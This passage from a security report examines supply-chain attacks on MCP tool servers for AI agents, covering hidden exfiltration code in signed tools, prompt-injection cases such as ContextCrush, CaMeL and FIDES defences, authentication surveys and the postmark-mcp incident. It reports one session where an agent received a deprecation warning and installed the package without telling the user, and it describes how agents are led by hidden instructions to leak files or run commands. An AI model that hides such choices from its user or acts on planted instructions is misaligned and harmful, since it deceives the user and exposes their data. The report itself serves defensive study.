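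The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because the case for a standard is about the signed document. A server and a host have to agree on the document's format, but a firm can enforce a tool list on its own. An MCP extension could standardize the format and leave enforcement to each firm. Model Context Protocol's *Extensions* defines an extension as an optional addition beyond the core protocol, and the rules for new proposals advise authors to try an idea as an extension first where possible.

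The design would need some changes before MCP could adopt it in full. Metere's specification offers a second way to deliver the document, in the server's reply to MCP's opening handshake, but the July 2026 revision of MCP removed that handshake eight weeks after the date on his paper. Local servers also need a separate solution, because one like invoice-reader has no website on which to publish the document.

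Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter* of June 2026 lists Metere's proposal as a draft, SEP-2809. The charter leaves open whether checks on the software supply chain belong in the protocol, in server registries or in a companion standard. By late November, SEP-2809 had not reached the project's index of accepted and final proposals. The project closes drafts that go 180 days without a sponsor, though an author who later finds one can reopen them.

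## Can a signed tool still leak data to a permitted destination?

Suppose the supplier of invoice-reader has hidden a routine in the package. The agent uses the tool on a salary sheet in the morning and on a scanned invoice in the afternoon. invoice-reader uploads the invoice to ocr.example, as it should, but includes the salary sheet in the same request. The user gets the right total. The signature is valid because the supplier signed the hidden routine along with everything else, and the proxy allows the request because a permitted program is sending a permitted type of request to a permitted address.

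Aun and colleagues built tools that behave like this and tested several defences against them. They count a leak whenever data reaches a destination that the user's organisation hasn't cleared to receive it. Sending salary data to ocr.example would therefore be a leak even if its operator isn't malicious, because the firm never agreed to share that data. An attacker benefits if they run ocr.example or can read what it stores, which would be easy for a supplier that operates its own text-recognition service.

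Hidden code in signed software is a known problem. In 2024, a backdoor turned up in maintainer-signed releases of XZ, a widely used compression library. Leaks through permitted destinations are also known, but the familiar cases, such as ForcedLeak and ContextCrush, used hidden instructions rather than hidden code. In ContextCrush, a poisoned documentation library led a coding agent to copy local files into an attacker-controlled GitHub issue, according to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026).

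### Memory between calls and mixing within a call

To say which data belongs in a request, the firm needs labels. Each item $x$ has a set of labels $\ell(x)$, and each destination $d$ has a clearance $c(d)$. The item may go to the destination only if

$$\ell(x) \subseteq c(d)$$

If the salary sheet is labeled "hr", the invoice is labeled "finance" and ocr.example is cleared only for "finance", then only the invoice may go there. Aun and colleagues use "invocation purity" to mean that each call sends a destination only data that the destination is cleared to receive. Hidden code can violate this property in two ways.

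One is to keep data between calls, as in the example above. A host usually starts a local server once and leaves it running for the whole session, so the same process receives both the salary sheet and the invoice. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, describes the July revision as having a stateless core, but that concerns the messages between client and server. The server process can still retain data from earlier calls.

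The other attack mixes items within a single call. The agent might ask invoice-reader to annotate an invoice and supply the salary sheet as a reference. The agent is allowed to read both files, but only the invoice may be sent to ocr.example. Restarting the program beforehand doesn't help, because the call itself delivers both files. A related attack takes the extra data from files the tool has permission to read but doesn't need for the call.

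### Testing 51 attacks

The team wrote five tool servers, which handled documents, databases, web pages, code checks and mail. Each had one benign release and several signed updates that contained hidden malicious code but still did their advertised job. The team ran the resulting 51 attack cases three times under each defence, for 153 runs per defence.

The tools worked in a fictional user's home directory, where each protected item contained a random marker. Servers that recorded everything they received stood in for the outside destinations. A separate program searched those recordings for the markers, including several encoded forms of them, and counted a leak if a marker reached a destination without the right clearance.

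| Defence | Runs with a detected leak | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and pinned key | 114 of 153 | 74.5% |
| The same, plus labels on tools' replies | 108 of 153 | 70.6% |
| The same, plus confinement to permitted files and destinations | 51 of 153 | 33.3% |
| The same, plus a fresh process for each call | 15 of 153 | 9.8% |
| Germline execution with one copy per call | 9 of 153 | 5.9% |
| Germline execution, the team's full method | 0 of 153 | 0% |

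Labels on replies stopped none of the leaks that the tools caused, so the second row makes labels look more effective than they were. In the six runs that account for the difference, the agent itself had forwarded protected data and the tool had leaked nothing.

Confinement stopped every attack that needed an unlisted destination. Starting a fresh process for each call then stopped most of the rest, including all the detected leaks from code that stayed dormant at first or waited for a marker in a document. This is the most useful result for a firm that wants to act now, because a host can restart a local server without new research software. Most of the remaining 15 leaks occurred when a single call held items of different sensitivity. In three of the 15, one malicious server left data for a second one to send.

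The percentages depend on which attacks the team chose to write, so they don't estimate the risk from an ordinary tool. The attack that carries data between calls leaked in only six of its 15 runs even when a signature was the sole defence. The test could also miss leaks. If a tool had disguised the marked data in a form that the search program didn't decode, the run would have counted as safe, which could make any of the defences look better than it is. The team also gives a proof for the full method that doesn't depend on how the data is encoded, but the proof has its own conditions.

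Inspecting the packages beforehand was a poor substitute. After the team obscured the malicious code, an automatic scan flagged one of the 52 malicious releases. A trial of three calls with decoy data flagged 28 but missed others, including those with dormant code.

### Generated attacks and a model-driven agent

To go beyond attacks written by hand, the team had a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, generate malicious versions of a note-reading tool. Of 189 attempts, 91 worked like the original and leaked data when no defence was in place. An allowlist stopped all 71 that sent data to an unlisted destination and none of the 20 that used a permitted one. With Germline execution, none of the 91 had a detected leak in three trials.

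The allowlist's overall success rate of 78% is therefore the share of generated attacks that used an unlisted destination. An attacker who knows the firm has an allowlist would have little reason to write such an attack. The team also selected and adapted this collection, and says it isn't an independent benchmark.

In the tests so far, scripts decided which tools to call. The team also ran seven document tasks in which a language model, Qwen3-32B, chose every call. The tool that kept data between calls leaked two markers per repetition under signatures, labels and confinement combined, and none under germline execution. The agent completed all seven tasks in each case, so a user who judged the tool by its work would not have noticed the leak.

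### Why MCPGuard-Dynamic didn't stop the leak

The team also ran the attack against MCPGuard-Dynamic, Meta's kernel-level defence. They wrote narrow policies for a session of six calls, in which the tools summarised HR and board documents, sent an invoice for text recognition and posted a press-release summary on a public blog. The malicious tool kept items from the HR and board calls and added them to the invoice request. It leaked them in all three trials under each of MCPGuard's seven configurations, including one that reapplies the policy before every call but doesn't clear the program's memory.

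This isn't a bug in MCPGuard, because the text-recognition service was on its list of permitted destinations. To distinguish the invoice from the salary sheet, MCPGuard would have to track which data came from which item, and it doesn't do that. Aun and colleagues didn't consider the result a bug either, and didn't report it to Meta as a vulnerability. The firm would be wrong to read "may contact ocr.example" as "sends ocr.example only invoices".

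Germline execution had no detected leak in the same session, but only the attack that carries data between calls gives a like-for-like comparison. The tool that takes extra files leaked under all seven configurations in MCPGuard's own test program, but the team's version of it sent nothing in this session even without a defence. So the evidence that germline execution stops the file-taking attack comes from the 153 scripted runs.

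The two methods could work together. MCPGuard would limit where each process connects, and germline execution would limit what data that process has. The team expects this to work but hasn't measured it.

### What CaMeL and FIDES track

Information-flow control labels data by who may see it and blocks transfers that break the labels. Recent designs apply it to agents, mainly as a defence against prompt injection. One of them is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. Suppose the user asks the agent to email the total on March's invoice to the firm's accountant. Following the description in *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to extend CaMeL, the request would go like this:

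1. A planning model reads the user's request, but not the invoice, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the invoice, extracts the total and sends the email.
2. An interpreter runs the program. To extract the total, it passes the invoice to a quarantined model that has no access to tools.
3. The interpreter stores the total with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
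4. Before the email tool runs, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. If the accountant isn't a permitted reader, it refuses.

White text in the invoice might make the quarantined model return the wrong total, but it can't add a step to the program. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and still completes a comparable share of the tasks.

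*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the tags can also stop a hidden instruction from sending private data in a plausible email, which a rule that simply permits email would allow.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a second design, FIDES, built at Microsoft. FIDES labels each piece of data with who may read it and whether it came from a trusted source. When it combines items, it keeps only the readers permitted for all of them. If Ana and Ben may read an invoice, and Ben and Carla may read a contract, only Ben may read a summary of both. FIDES can also hide untrusted text behind a variable name, so the planning model can pass an invoice from one tool to another without reading it.

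Before each tool call, FIDES can require that untrusted data did not influence the decision to take a consequential action, and that everyone who will receive the data being sent is a permitted reader. In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without these checks. With the checks on, and after the team corrected the benchmark's scoring by hand, no attacks succeeded against FIDES.

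The checks reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. Without any attack, FIDES completed 52.5% of the banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for the ordinary agent. Some of these failures were intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules treat as untrusted. Others happened because GPT-4o handled the variables badly, and the reasoning model o1 did better. Both models are old now, so the gap may well be smaller with newer ones. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) expects CaMeL to complete more tasks as models improve at writing code and planning.

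### The assumption that hidden memory breaks

When a tool returns a result, FIDES has to give it a label. Costa and colleagues calculate it as

$$\ell_{\text{result}} = \ell_f \;\sqcup\; \bigsqcup_{a}\ell_a \;\sqcup\; \bigsqcup_{x \in R(f)} \tau(x)$$

Here $\ell_f$ is the label on the decision to call tool $f$, $\ell_a$ is the label of each argument, and $\tau(x)$ is the label of each stored item the tool may read. The symbol $\sqcup$ combines labels into one at least as strict as each of them. The calculation is sound if $R(f)$ lists everything the tool can read. A supplier who hides a salary sheet in the program's memory won't list it in $R(f)$, so the result's label will be too permissive.

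Costa and colleagues assume that an attacker tampers with the data that tools read, and they treat the agent's configuration, including its tool descriptions, as trusted. They did not aim to stop a signed tool from leaking data to a permitted destination.

Aun and colleagues tested the assumption on CaMeL's published interpreter, using plans they wrote by hand. A tool received a private email in one call and returned its text in the next. CaMeL labelled the second reply as public and allowed the agent to send it to an untrusted recipient, although it blocked the agent from sending the same email directly. This worked only if the operator had declared the tool free of side effects. Without that declaration, CaMeL's default policy blocked the tool's first call.

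They didn't run the test on FIDES. They report that no code was available to them, although the paper by Costa and colleagues links to a public repository with accompanying code. The claim about FIDES therefore rests on its published description.

Also, labels on replies control only what the agent does with a result. Invoice-reader contacts ocr.example from its own process, and that request doesn't pass through the planning model or the label check, which is why labels stopped none of the tools' own leaks in the 153 runs.

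### How germline execution works

Germline execution leaves the hidden code in place and controls what data it can reach. Software on the user's machine, called the broker, starts each tool and makes all network requests for it. In the call that annotates an invoice with the salary sheet as a reference, it works like this:

1. When the firm installs invoice-reader, the broker checks the signature and starts the program in a confined process, the germline. This process loads the code but never receives the user's data.
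2. Before the call, the broker works out which items each recipient may see. ocr.example may see the invoice, and the agent may see both files. The broker uses only labels and the destinations that the tool's signed manifest declares, not the contents of the files.
3. It checks that the germline still has no channel through which data could arrive, then makes a copy of it for ocr.example. This copy receives the invoice, plus the name of the salary sheet with nothing inside.
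4. The broker sends the copy's request to ocr.example, records the reply and destroys the copy.
5. It makes a second copy for the agent, with both files. If this copy tries to contact ocr.example, the broker doesn't send the request. It compares the request with the one from the first copy. If they match, it returns the recorded reply, and if they differ, it returns a placeholder and records the mismatch.
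6. The second copy returns its result to the agent, with a label that covers both files, and the broker destroys it.

The hidden routine runs in both copies, but it can't send the salary sheet to ocr.example because the only copy with the sheet can't reach that domain.

Some legitimate tools need to keep data between calls, such as a login or a list of notes. The broker stores this data outside the copies of the tool, in separate compartments for different clearances. It labels each entry to reflect all the data the copy had received when it wrote the entry, so a later call can't turn an HR item into public data.

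The proof states that the requests which reach destination $d$ are a function of five inputs:

$$\mathrm{Delivered}(d) = F_r\big(m,\; X|_{V(d)},\; \sigma,\; \tau,\; R\big)$$

$F_r$ is the behaviour of release $r$. Its inputs are the public details $m$ of the call, the contents $X|_{V(d)}$ of the items that $d$ may see, the compartment $\sigma$ for that clearance, a clock and random seed $\tau$ that the broker supplies, and the replies $R$ that the copy may receive. The salary sheet isn't among these inputs, so it can't affect what ocr.example gets, whatever the code does. This depends on the broker, the operating system and the confinement of each copy working correctly.

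Step 2 has to use declared destinations because the tool's choice of whom to contact can itself leak data. If the broker saved time by making a copy for ocr.example only when the copy with both files tried to contact it, the hidden code could contact ocr.example or stay silent depending on something in the salary sheet. Whether a request arrived would then reveal one bit. In a test, a destination recovered all 64 bits of a secret over 64 calls with this shortcut, and none with declared destinations.

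The method often prevents a leak without revealing that someone attempted it. The broker recorded a mismatch in only 12 of the 153 attack runs, because most calls need just one copy, which leaves nothing to compare it with. The broker also refused to start two of the malicious releases, but otherwise the firm would usually get no warning and keep using the tool.

### What it costs in time

The team measured typical calls under three arrangements. The figures are median times in milliseconds, and those for the two alternatives follow from the differences that the team reports:

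| Call | Copies | Process left running | Germline execution | Fresh process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 1 | under 0.1 | 10 | 282 |
| Calculates statistics | 1 | 7 | 22 | 290 |
| Summarises a document | 1 | 2 | 49 | 107 |
| Summarises several documents | 3 | 3 | 97 | 103 |

Germline execution is much faster than a fresh process when a program is slow to start, because the germline has already loaded the code. With three copies, the advantage almost disappears because they run one after another. In the team's session of 33 honest calls, 31 needed only one copy, but a firm that often mixes documents of different sensitivity would need more copies.

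Even the slower calls add little to an agent's running time compared with the model. The median task took 2.04 seconds with germline execution and between 1.81 and 1.97 seconds with the other defences. Four official MCP servers ran without code changes and gave the same answers in 780 calls, except for the current time. The Git server needed slightly looser file permissions.

### What the firm would have to supply

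Preventing these leaks depends on the firm labelling its documents, for example as "hr" or "finance", and deciding which destinations may receive each kind. If an employee saves the salary sheet in a folder labelled "finance", germline execution will let it go to ocr.example. Costa and colleagues face the same problem and suggest inferring some labels, such as by treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, though people may have shared the email more widely.

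The method treats file names and call arguments as public, so they need particular care. A file name that mentions an employee's dismissal would reveal it even if the file's contents stayed hidden. This gap could also matter for tool poisoning. If a tool's descriptor leads the model to copy a conversation into a text argument, the text apparently counts as public unless the host first turns it into a labelled item.

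A correct label also doesn't protect the invoices from ocr.example itself. If the attacker runs that service, they receive every invoice the firm sends for text recognition. The method doesn't check whether an action is wanted, so it would allow a harmful command to delete files, since such a command need not contain any secret.

The proof does not cover timing, and a program can signal data by how long it takes to act. When the team ran copies side by side, one could send another 38 to 48 bits per second this way. Running them in sequence cut this to at most 0.61 bits per second. At that rate, a 256-bit key would still take only about seven minutes to leak, though a long document would take days.

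The broker can't copy a remote server such as docs.example, because the program runs on someone else's machine. Instead it labels every reply as if it contained the most sensitive data the server may receive. In one test, this prevented a remote tool from passing private data to a public site through the agent. It also blocked all three public posts that a benign remote tool tried to make, whereas ordinary labels blocked one.

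Local tools may also need changes. A tool that keeps its state in ordinary program memory would lose that state after every call until a developer moved it to the broker's compartments. The prototype supports tools written in Python, and the team leaves simultaneous calls and large deployments for later work.

As of late November 2026, no independent test of germline execution appeared to have been published, and outsiders couldn't easily run one. Aun and colleagues plan to release the prototype and results with the conference version of their paper, and to share the malicious tools only with researchers who ask for them.

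## Do deployed tools and registries use these controls?

A firm can narrow a scope, check a signature or block a network destination without research software. It is harder to find out how many firms and suppliers do so. Several surveys from 2025 and 2026 examined how tool servers handle credentials, but they measured different things, and hardly anyone has measured the use of signatures or egress policies.

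### How open-source servers log in to other services

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reports a survey of open-source MCP servers by Astrix, which sells credential management for AI agents. Astrix downloaded the README files of 5,205 GitHub repositories and used a language model to identify the credentials each server needs. About 88% of servers needed credentials. About 53% relied on API keys or personal access tokens, which tend to stay valid until someone replaces them, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

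These figures are rough. The model couldn't identify the type of credential for 26.4% of servers. About 30% of the repositories were not real servers, so the percentages are apparently based on fewer than 4,000 servers. The search also favoured repositories with many stars, GitHub's measure of popularity.

The 8.5% describes how servers log in to the services behind them, as invoice-reader does with its key for ocr.example, not whether they follow MCP's authorization rules. Under MCP's rules, local servers should take such credentials from their environment, and Astrix found that 79% of API keys arrived through environment variables. Another reason for the static keys, according to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), is that many of the services behind the tools don't support OAuth. About 60% of the servers that need credentials use a key whose permissions MCP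 can't narrow.

### How many remote servers ask for credentials

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed what remote servers require from clients. They used FOFA and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected machines, to find 28,715 candidates. They sent each one an MCP handshake, and 7,973 replied as live servers. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one that wasn't a real MCP server.

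Bloomberry (2026), a business-data site, tracked only servers that companies run for outside users. The most recent figures come from AllMCPs, a directory that tests the servers it lists. It shared its data with Aleinikov (2026), a cloud engineer, who published the results in December in *MCP Server Security Best Practices (2026)*.

| Source | Date | Remote servers | No authentication | OAuth | Static keys |
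|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberry | February 2026 | 1,412 | 38.7% | Not given | Not given |
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 7,973 | 40.55% | 30.45% | 29% |
| AllMCPs, in Aleinikov | 30 November 2026 | 8,774 | 53% | 34% | 6% |

Each survey found its servers in a different way, so the rise from 39% to 53% isn't evidence that security got worse during 2026. AllMCPs also counted a server as unauthenticated if it returned its list of tools without a credential. The 53% would therefore include servers that show the list to anyone but require a token to run a tool, as Google's Gmail server apparently does.

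Many open servers also have little to protect. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection and found mostly tests and demonstrations. One exception was a customer database that its owner had meant to keep internal. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses.

The total number of exposed servers is even less certain than the percentages. *MCP Servers on the Internet* describes a scan by Censys, a company that maps the public internet. By 28 April 2026, four days after it began, the scan had found 12,520 MCP services, of which 11,379 listed at least one tool. Eight days later the total was over 21,000. Around 90 services in the April data offered tools with names such as `run_command`, but Censys didn't try to run any of them. It suspected that one server, which advertised a production database and many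 API keys, was a honeypot, a fake system set up to attract attackers.

### OAuth doesn't guarantee a sound login

Zhou and colleagues also tested the OAuth logins of 119 servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Some of these flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. Flaws in Dynamic Client Registration, which MCP has since deprecated, affected 96.6% of the servers.

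The selection of servers probably made the results look worse. The team tested only servers that advertised Dynamic Client Registration, because it could not automate manual registration. It also had to leave out 316 servers behind strict company access controls, which may well have been better protected. The tests still show that counting the servers that use OAuth doesn't measure how many enforce their permissions correctly. None of these surveys reports how much access the servers' scopes give.

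Most servers in the Censys scan also appeared to use old rules. About 89% reported the March 2025 protocol revision, which came before MCP required clients to name the server a token is for. Only 88 services reported the November 2025 revision. The scan may overstate how many servers were out of date. In MCP's old handshake, the client proposed a version, and a server that supported it had to answer with the same one. Censys regarded the March 2025 revision as the latest, so if its scanner proposed that version, up-to-date servers that supported it would have reported it too.

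### What a public scan can't show about private servers

An internet scan can't reach a server inside a company's network or find a local server such as invoice-reader. Zhou and colleagues exclude company-internal networks from their study for this reason. Private servers might be safer than public ones, because a firm's own staff set them up for a known group of users. They might also be less safe, because an operator who expects the network to keep strangers out may not require a login. The exposed customer database is an example of this risk.

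Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You’re Not Governing* (2026) summarises *Lethal by Design*, a spring report by Noma, the security firm that found ForcedLeak. Noma analysed hundreds of popular MCP servers and Skills, which are files of written instructions for an agent, and sorted their capabilities into eight risky categories. It found that 76% of the MCP servers in use inside organisations had high-risk capabilities. About 60% could change data or system state, and one in four popular servers let an agent run arbitrary code.

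These are counts of what tools can do, not of security flaws; a tool that saves invoices, for example, has to change data. The figures also depend heavily on definitions and samples. *Your AI Can Be Given Secret Instructions in Plain English* (2026) reports a scan of 33,563 published server builds by Island, a company that makes a secure browser. Island's software found code that could execute commands in 7.8% of them, far below Noma's one in four. Noma chose popular servers, while Island looked at published packages in general and searched for particular patterns in their code.

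According to Help Net Security, Noma found that half of the servers that can communicate externally also take in untrusted content and have access to sensitive data. An instruction hidden in that content could cause such a server to find private data and send it out without involving any other tool.

### Nobody has counted signatures or egress policies

No published figure appears to exist for the share of MCP tools that have a signed release or descriptor, or for the share that run under an egress policy. Use of egress policies would be difficult to measure from outside because the rules are set on the user's machine or network. For example, the firewall rules around a firm's local copy of a tool server can't be determined from the server's public address. Package signatures should be easier to count, since registries such as npm, the main one for JavaScript, publish signing and build records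 for the packages that have them.

The nearest available measure comes from Island's July 2026 scan. Among packages with an identifiable owner, 92% had no link to an organisation whose domain GitHub had verified. Island calls this a weak proxy. An owner's verification status doesn't show whether its packages are signed. Where Island knew the number of maintainers, 84% of packages listed just one, so an attacker would often need to take over only one account to publish a malicious update.

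### What the official registry verifies

The official MCP Registry, a public index of tool servers, checks that publishers control the names they publish under. Names are based on GitHub accounts or reversed web domains. Publishing `io.github.maria/invoice-reader` requires logging in to the GitHub account "maria", and publishing `com.example/invoice-reader` requires proving control of example.com.

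This check prevents a stranger from using a company's domain in a server's name. It doesn't show that the publisher is honest or that the code is safe. An attacker can pass it with their own GitHub account and a convincing server name. Someone who buys a company's expired domain could presumably pass it too, for the same reason that an expired domain exposed Salesforce's customers.

The official MCP Registry also holds information about servers but not their code. An entry for a local server points to a package on npm, PyPI (for Python) or another package registry. For an npm package, the MCP Registry checks that the package's manifest repeats the server's registered name, so a publisher can't claim someone else's package. It leaves file storage and malware scanning to the package registries and other catalogues. Hosts are meant to use catalogues that draw on the MCP Registry rather than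 read it directly. These catalogues can add their own checks, so the protection a user gets depends largely on which one the host has chosen.

Docker's MCP Catalog adds checks on how a server was built. A supplier can submit source code, which Docker builds into a container image and signs, attaching a build record and a list of the software inside. The build doesn't run on the supplier's laptop, so malware there can't alter the finished image. A supplier may instead submit an image it built itself, but that image doesn't get Docker's signature or build record. In both cases the supplier writes the source code, so the program itself may be harmful.

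A server with an official badge in a catalogue may still not require OAuth. AllMCPs marks 396 listings as official or verified by their owner. Aleinikov found that 44% of the official servers required OAuth, compared with 34% of community servers.

Open catalogues also attract fake tools. Island found about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories in one campaign, of which more than 800 posed as Skills or MCP servers. These appeared over 600 times in public AI registries and catalogues. When Island asked Gemini and ChatGPT for a Walmart MCP server, both recommended a malicious repository. An agent that picks its own tools therefore needs a list of approved publishers, because an attacker can easily get a catalogue entry and produce a well-written README.

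### postmark-mcp copied emails through a permitted service

Postmark sends email for other companies' software. In 2025 someone published an npm package called postmark-mcp, which let an agent send email through Postmark. Postmark was not involved and has said that it never published an MCP server on npm. According to Island, versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 looked clean and came out in quick succession. Version 1.0.16 added a hidden BCC recipient to every email, so an outsider received a copy.

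Researchers estimated from the likely number of installations that the package could have forwarded 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day.

Whether a signature would have helped depends on which keys the host trusted. The attacker could have signed version 1.0.16 with the same key as earlier versions, so pinning the publisher's key at the first installation wouldn't have stopped it. If the host had accepted only a key it knew to be Postmark's, it would have refused every version. The official registry's name check could also have exposed the impostor, because the attacker didn't control Postmark's domain, but it wouldn't have helped a developer who installed the package directly from npm.

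A narrow scope wouldn't have stopped the package from copying emails to an extra recipient, because it needed permission to send email, and that includes choosing recipients. A key without access to old messages or account settings would have limited other damage.

An ordinary egress policy would have failed as well. The package could put the extra address in its request to Postmark, and Postmark's servers would deliver the copy, so the package didn't have to contact the attacker. A proxy that allowed only requests to Postmark to send mail would have let this through. To block it, the proxy would have had to read the recipients in the request and compare them with those in the agent's tool call.

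The simplest protection would have been to pin an exact version. Help Net Security notes that a server set to `@latest` fetches any new release each time the agent loads it. A host that had recorded the hash of version 1.0.15 would have blocked 1.0.16 until someone approved it. The reviewer would have had to read the code, because the package could add a recipient without changing its tool descriptors.

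### Agents install genuine packages that nobody maintains

In November 2026 Glow Labs, the research group of the company Glow Security, described almost the opposite problem, in which packages were what they claimed to be but their maintainers had abandoned them. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* reports that Glow reviewed transcripts of real coding sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated MCP server. In 98% of them, the agent appears to have taken the package's name from its training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package.

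In one case, a developer asked for a GitHub server. GitHub maintains its own, but the agent chose an old example server from Anthropic that, according to its repository, will receive no more security updates. Glow found the same behaviour in several hosts and in models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The study looked only at sessions with a deprecated server, so it doesn't show how often agents make this mistake, and the 98% figure covers only why they made it.

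The old packages are widely used, though. The ones Glow counted have had more than 17.3 million npm downloads since July 2025. One machine can download the same package many times, so this is not the number of users.

Glow found four serious flaws in the old servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser through a program called Puppeteer. A hidden instruction on a web page can make the agent start any other program instead of the browser, and so run the attacker's commands. The developer has already approved browsing, so the host doesn't ask again. Glow knew of no attacks that had used the flaw. The maintainers replied that they had archived the server in May 2025 and wouldn't fix it, but would consider marking the npm package as deprecated.

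A signature check would pass these packages because the code is authentic and unchanged. Pinning a version would keep the flaw in place. An egress policy could limit where the attacker's commands send data, but a browser tool usually needs access to many websites, so the policy would have to be broad. The host also needs to check whether anyone still maintains the package, which is separate from who published it. Short-lived signed metadata could in principle show this, because the maintainers of an abandoned project would stop renewing it. But npm keeps distributing these packages whether or not their owners are active.

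A deprecation warning may not be enough either. In one session, the agent looked up the package, received npm's deprecation warning and installed the package without telling the user. Owners also cannot easily withdraw a popular package. npm refuses to remove a package that has several owners, that other public packages depend on, or that had 300 or more downloads in the last week. The old GitHub server had six owners and 185,239 downloads in a week.

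Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, thinks the owners should fix the flaws, because only that protects people who keep using the servers. He also suggests that security companies use the checks many hosts can already run before an action. A firm could use such a check to refuse packages not on its approved list. Glow is a security company and may benefit from that advice, but a firm can write the list itself.

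### The dispute over commands that start local servers

A host starts a local server by running a command from its configuration, such as `npx invoice-reader`. In April 2026, OX Security argued that this is a design flaw in MCP itself. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* describes how OX Security's researchers reached that conclusion.

OX's researchers began with GPT Researcher, a program that let users add a local MCP server by typing in a command and its arguments. They entered an ordinary operating-system command instead. No MCP server started and the program reported an error, but the command had already run. They traced the behaviour through a LangChain library to Anthropic's original MCP code. OX says it ran commands on six companies' live services, and that its reports led to ten vulnerability identifiers rated high or critical. Its estimate of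 200,000 servers at risk refers to possible exposure, not confirmed break-ins.

Anthropic and LangChain both said the behaviour was expected. Anthropic told OX that it wasn't a valid vulnerability because the user must explicitly permit the change to the configuration file. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with local server connections and to make developers responsible for securing their own code. OX replied that tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to find and fix a danger built into the official software kits.

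Anthropic's answer is reasonable for a program on the user's own computer. The user could run the same command in a terminal, so MCP gives them no new power, provided they understand what they approve. The answer is much weaker for a web service such as the ones OX attacked. There, a stranger may enter and approve a command that runs on the service operator's machine, so the approval doesn't protect the operator.

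The web service made the immediate mistake by passing a stranger's text to a function that runs commands. But if many developers make the same mistake with an official kit, a safer default would prevent more harm than a warning. The kit could, for example, refuse any command that the developer hadn't listed in advance. The list would need care, because allowing `npx` with any arguments would let a stranger install and run any package on npm. Jake Moore of the security company ESET suspected that a full fix would be hard without breaking existing uses.

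In its May 2026 guidance, the NSA concluded that MCP's specification falls short on important security and privacy protections, which gives some support to OX's broader complaint. That conclusion is about the protocol as a whole and doesn't settle who should have prevented this attack.

Scopes and signatures do little to stop a stranger from running a command through the custom local server feature. The command runs before any tool call, so there is no token whose scopes could be checked, and signatures don't prevent the misuse of genuine programs already on the machine. An egress policy could stop the command from sending data to an unlisted host, but not from deleting files. Operators can remove the feature if they don't need it, or run each server in a separate container without access to the rest of the service if they do.
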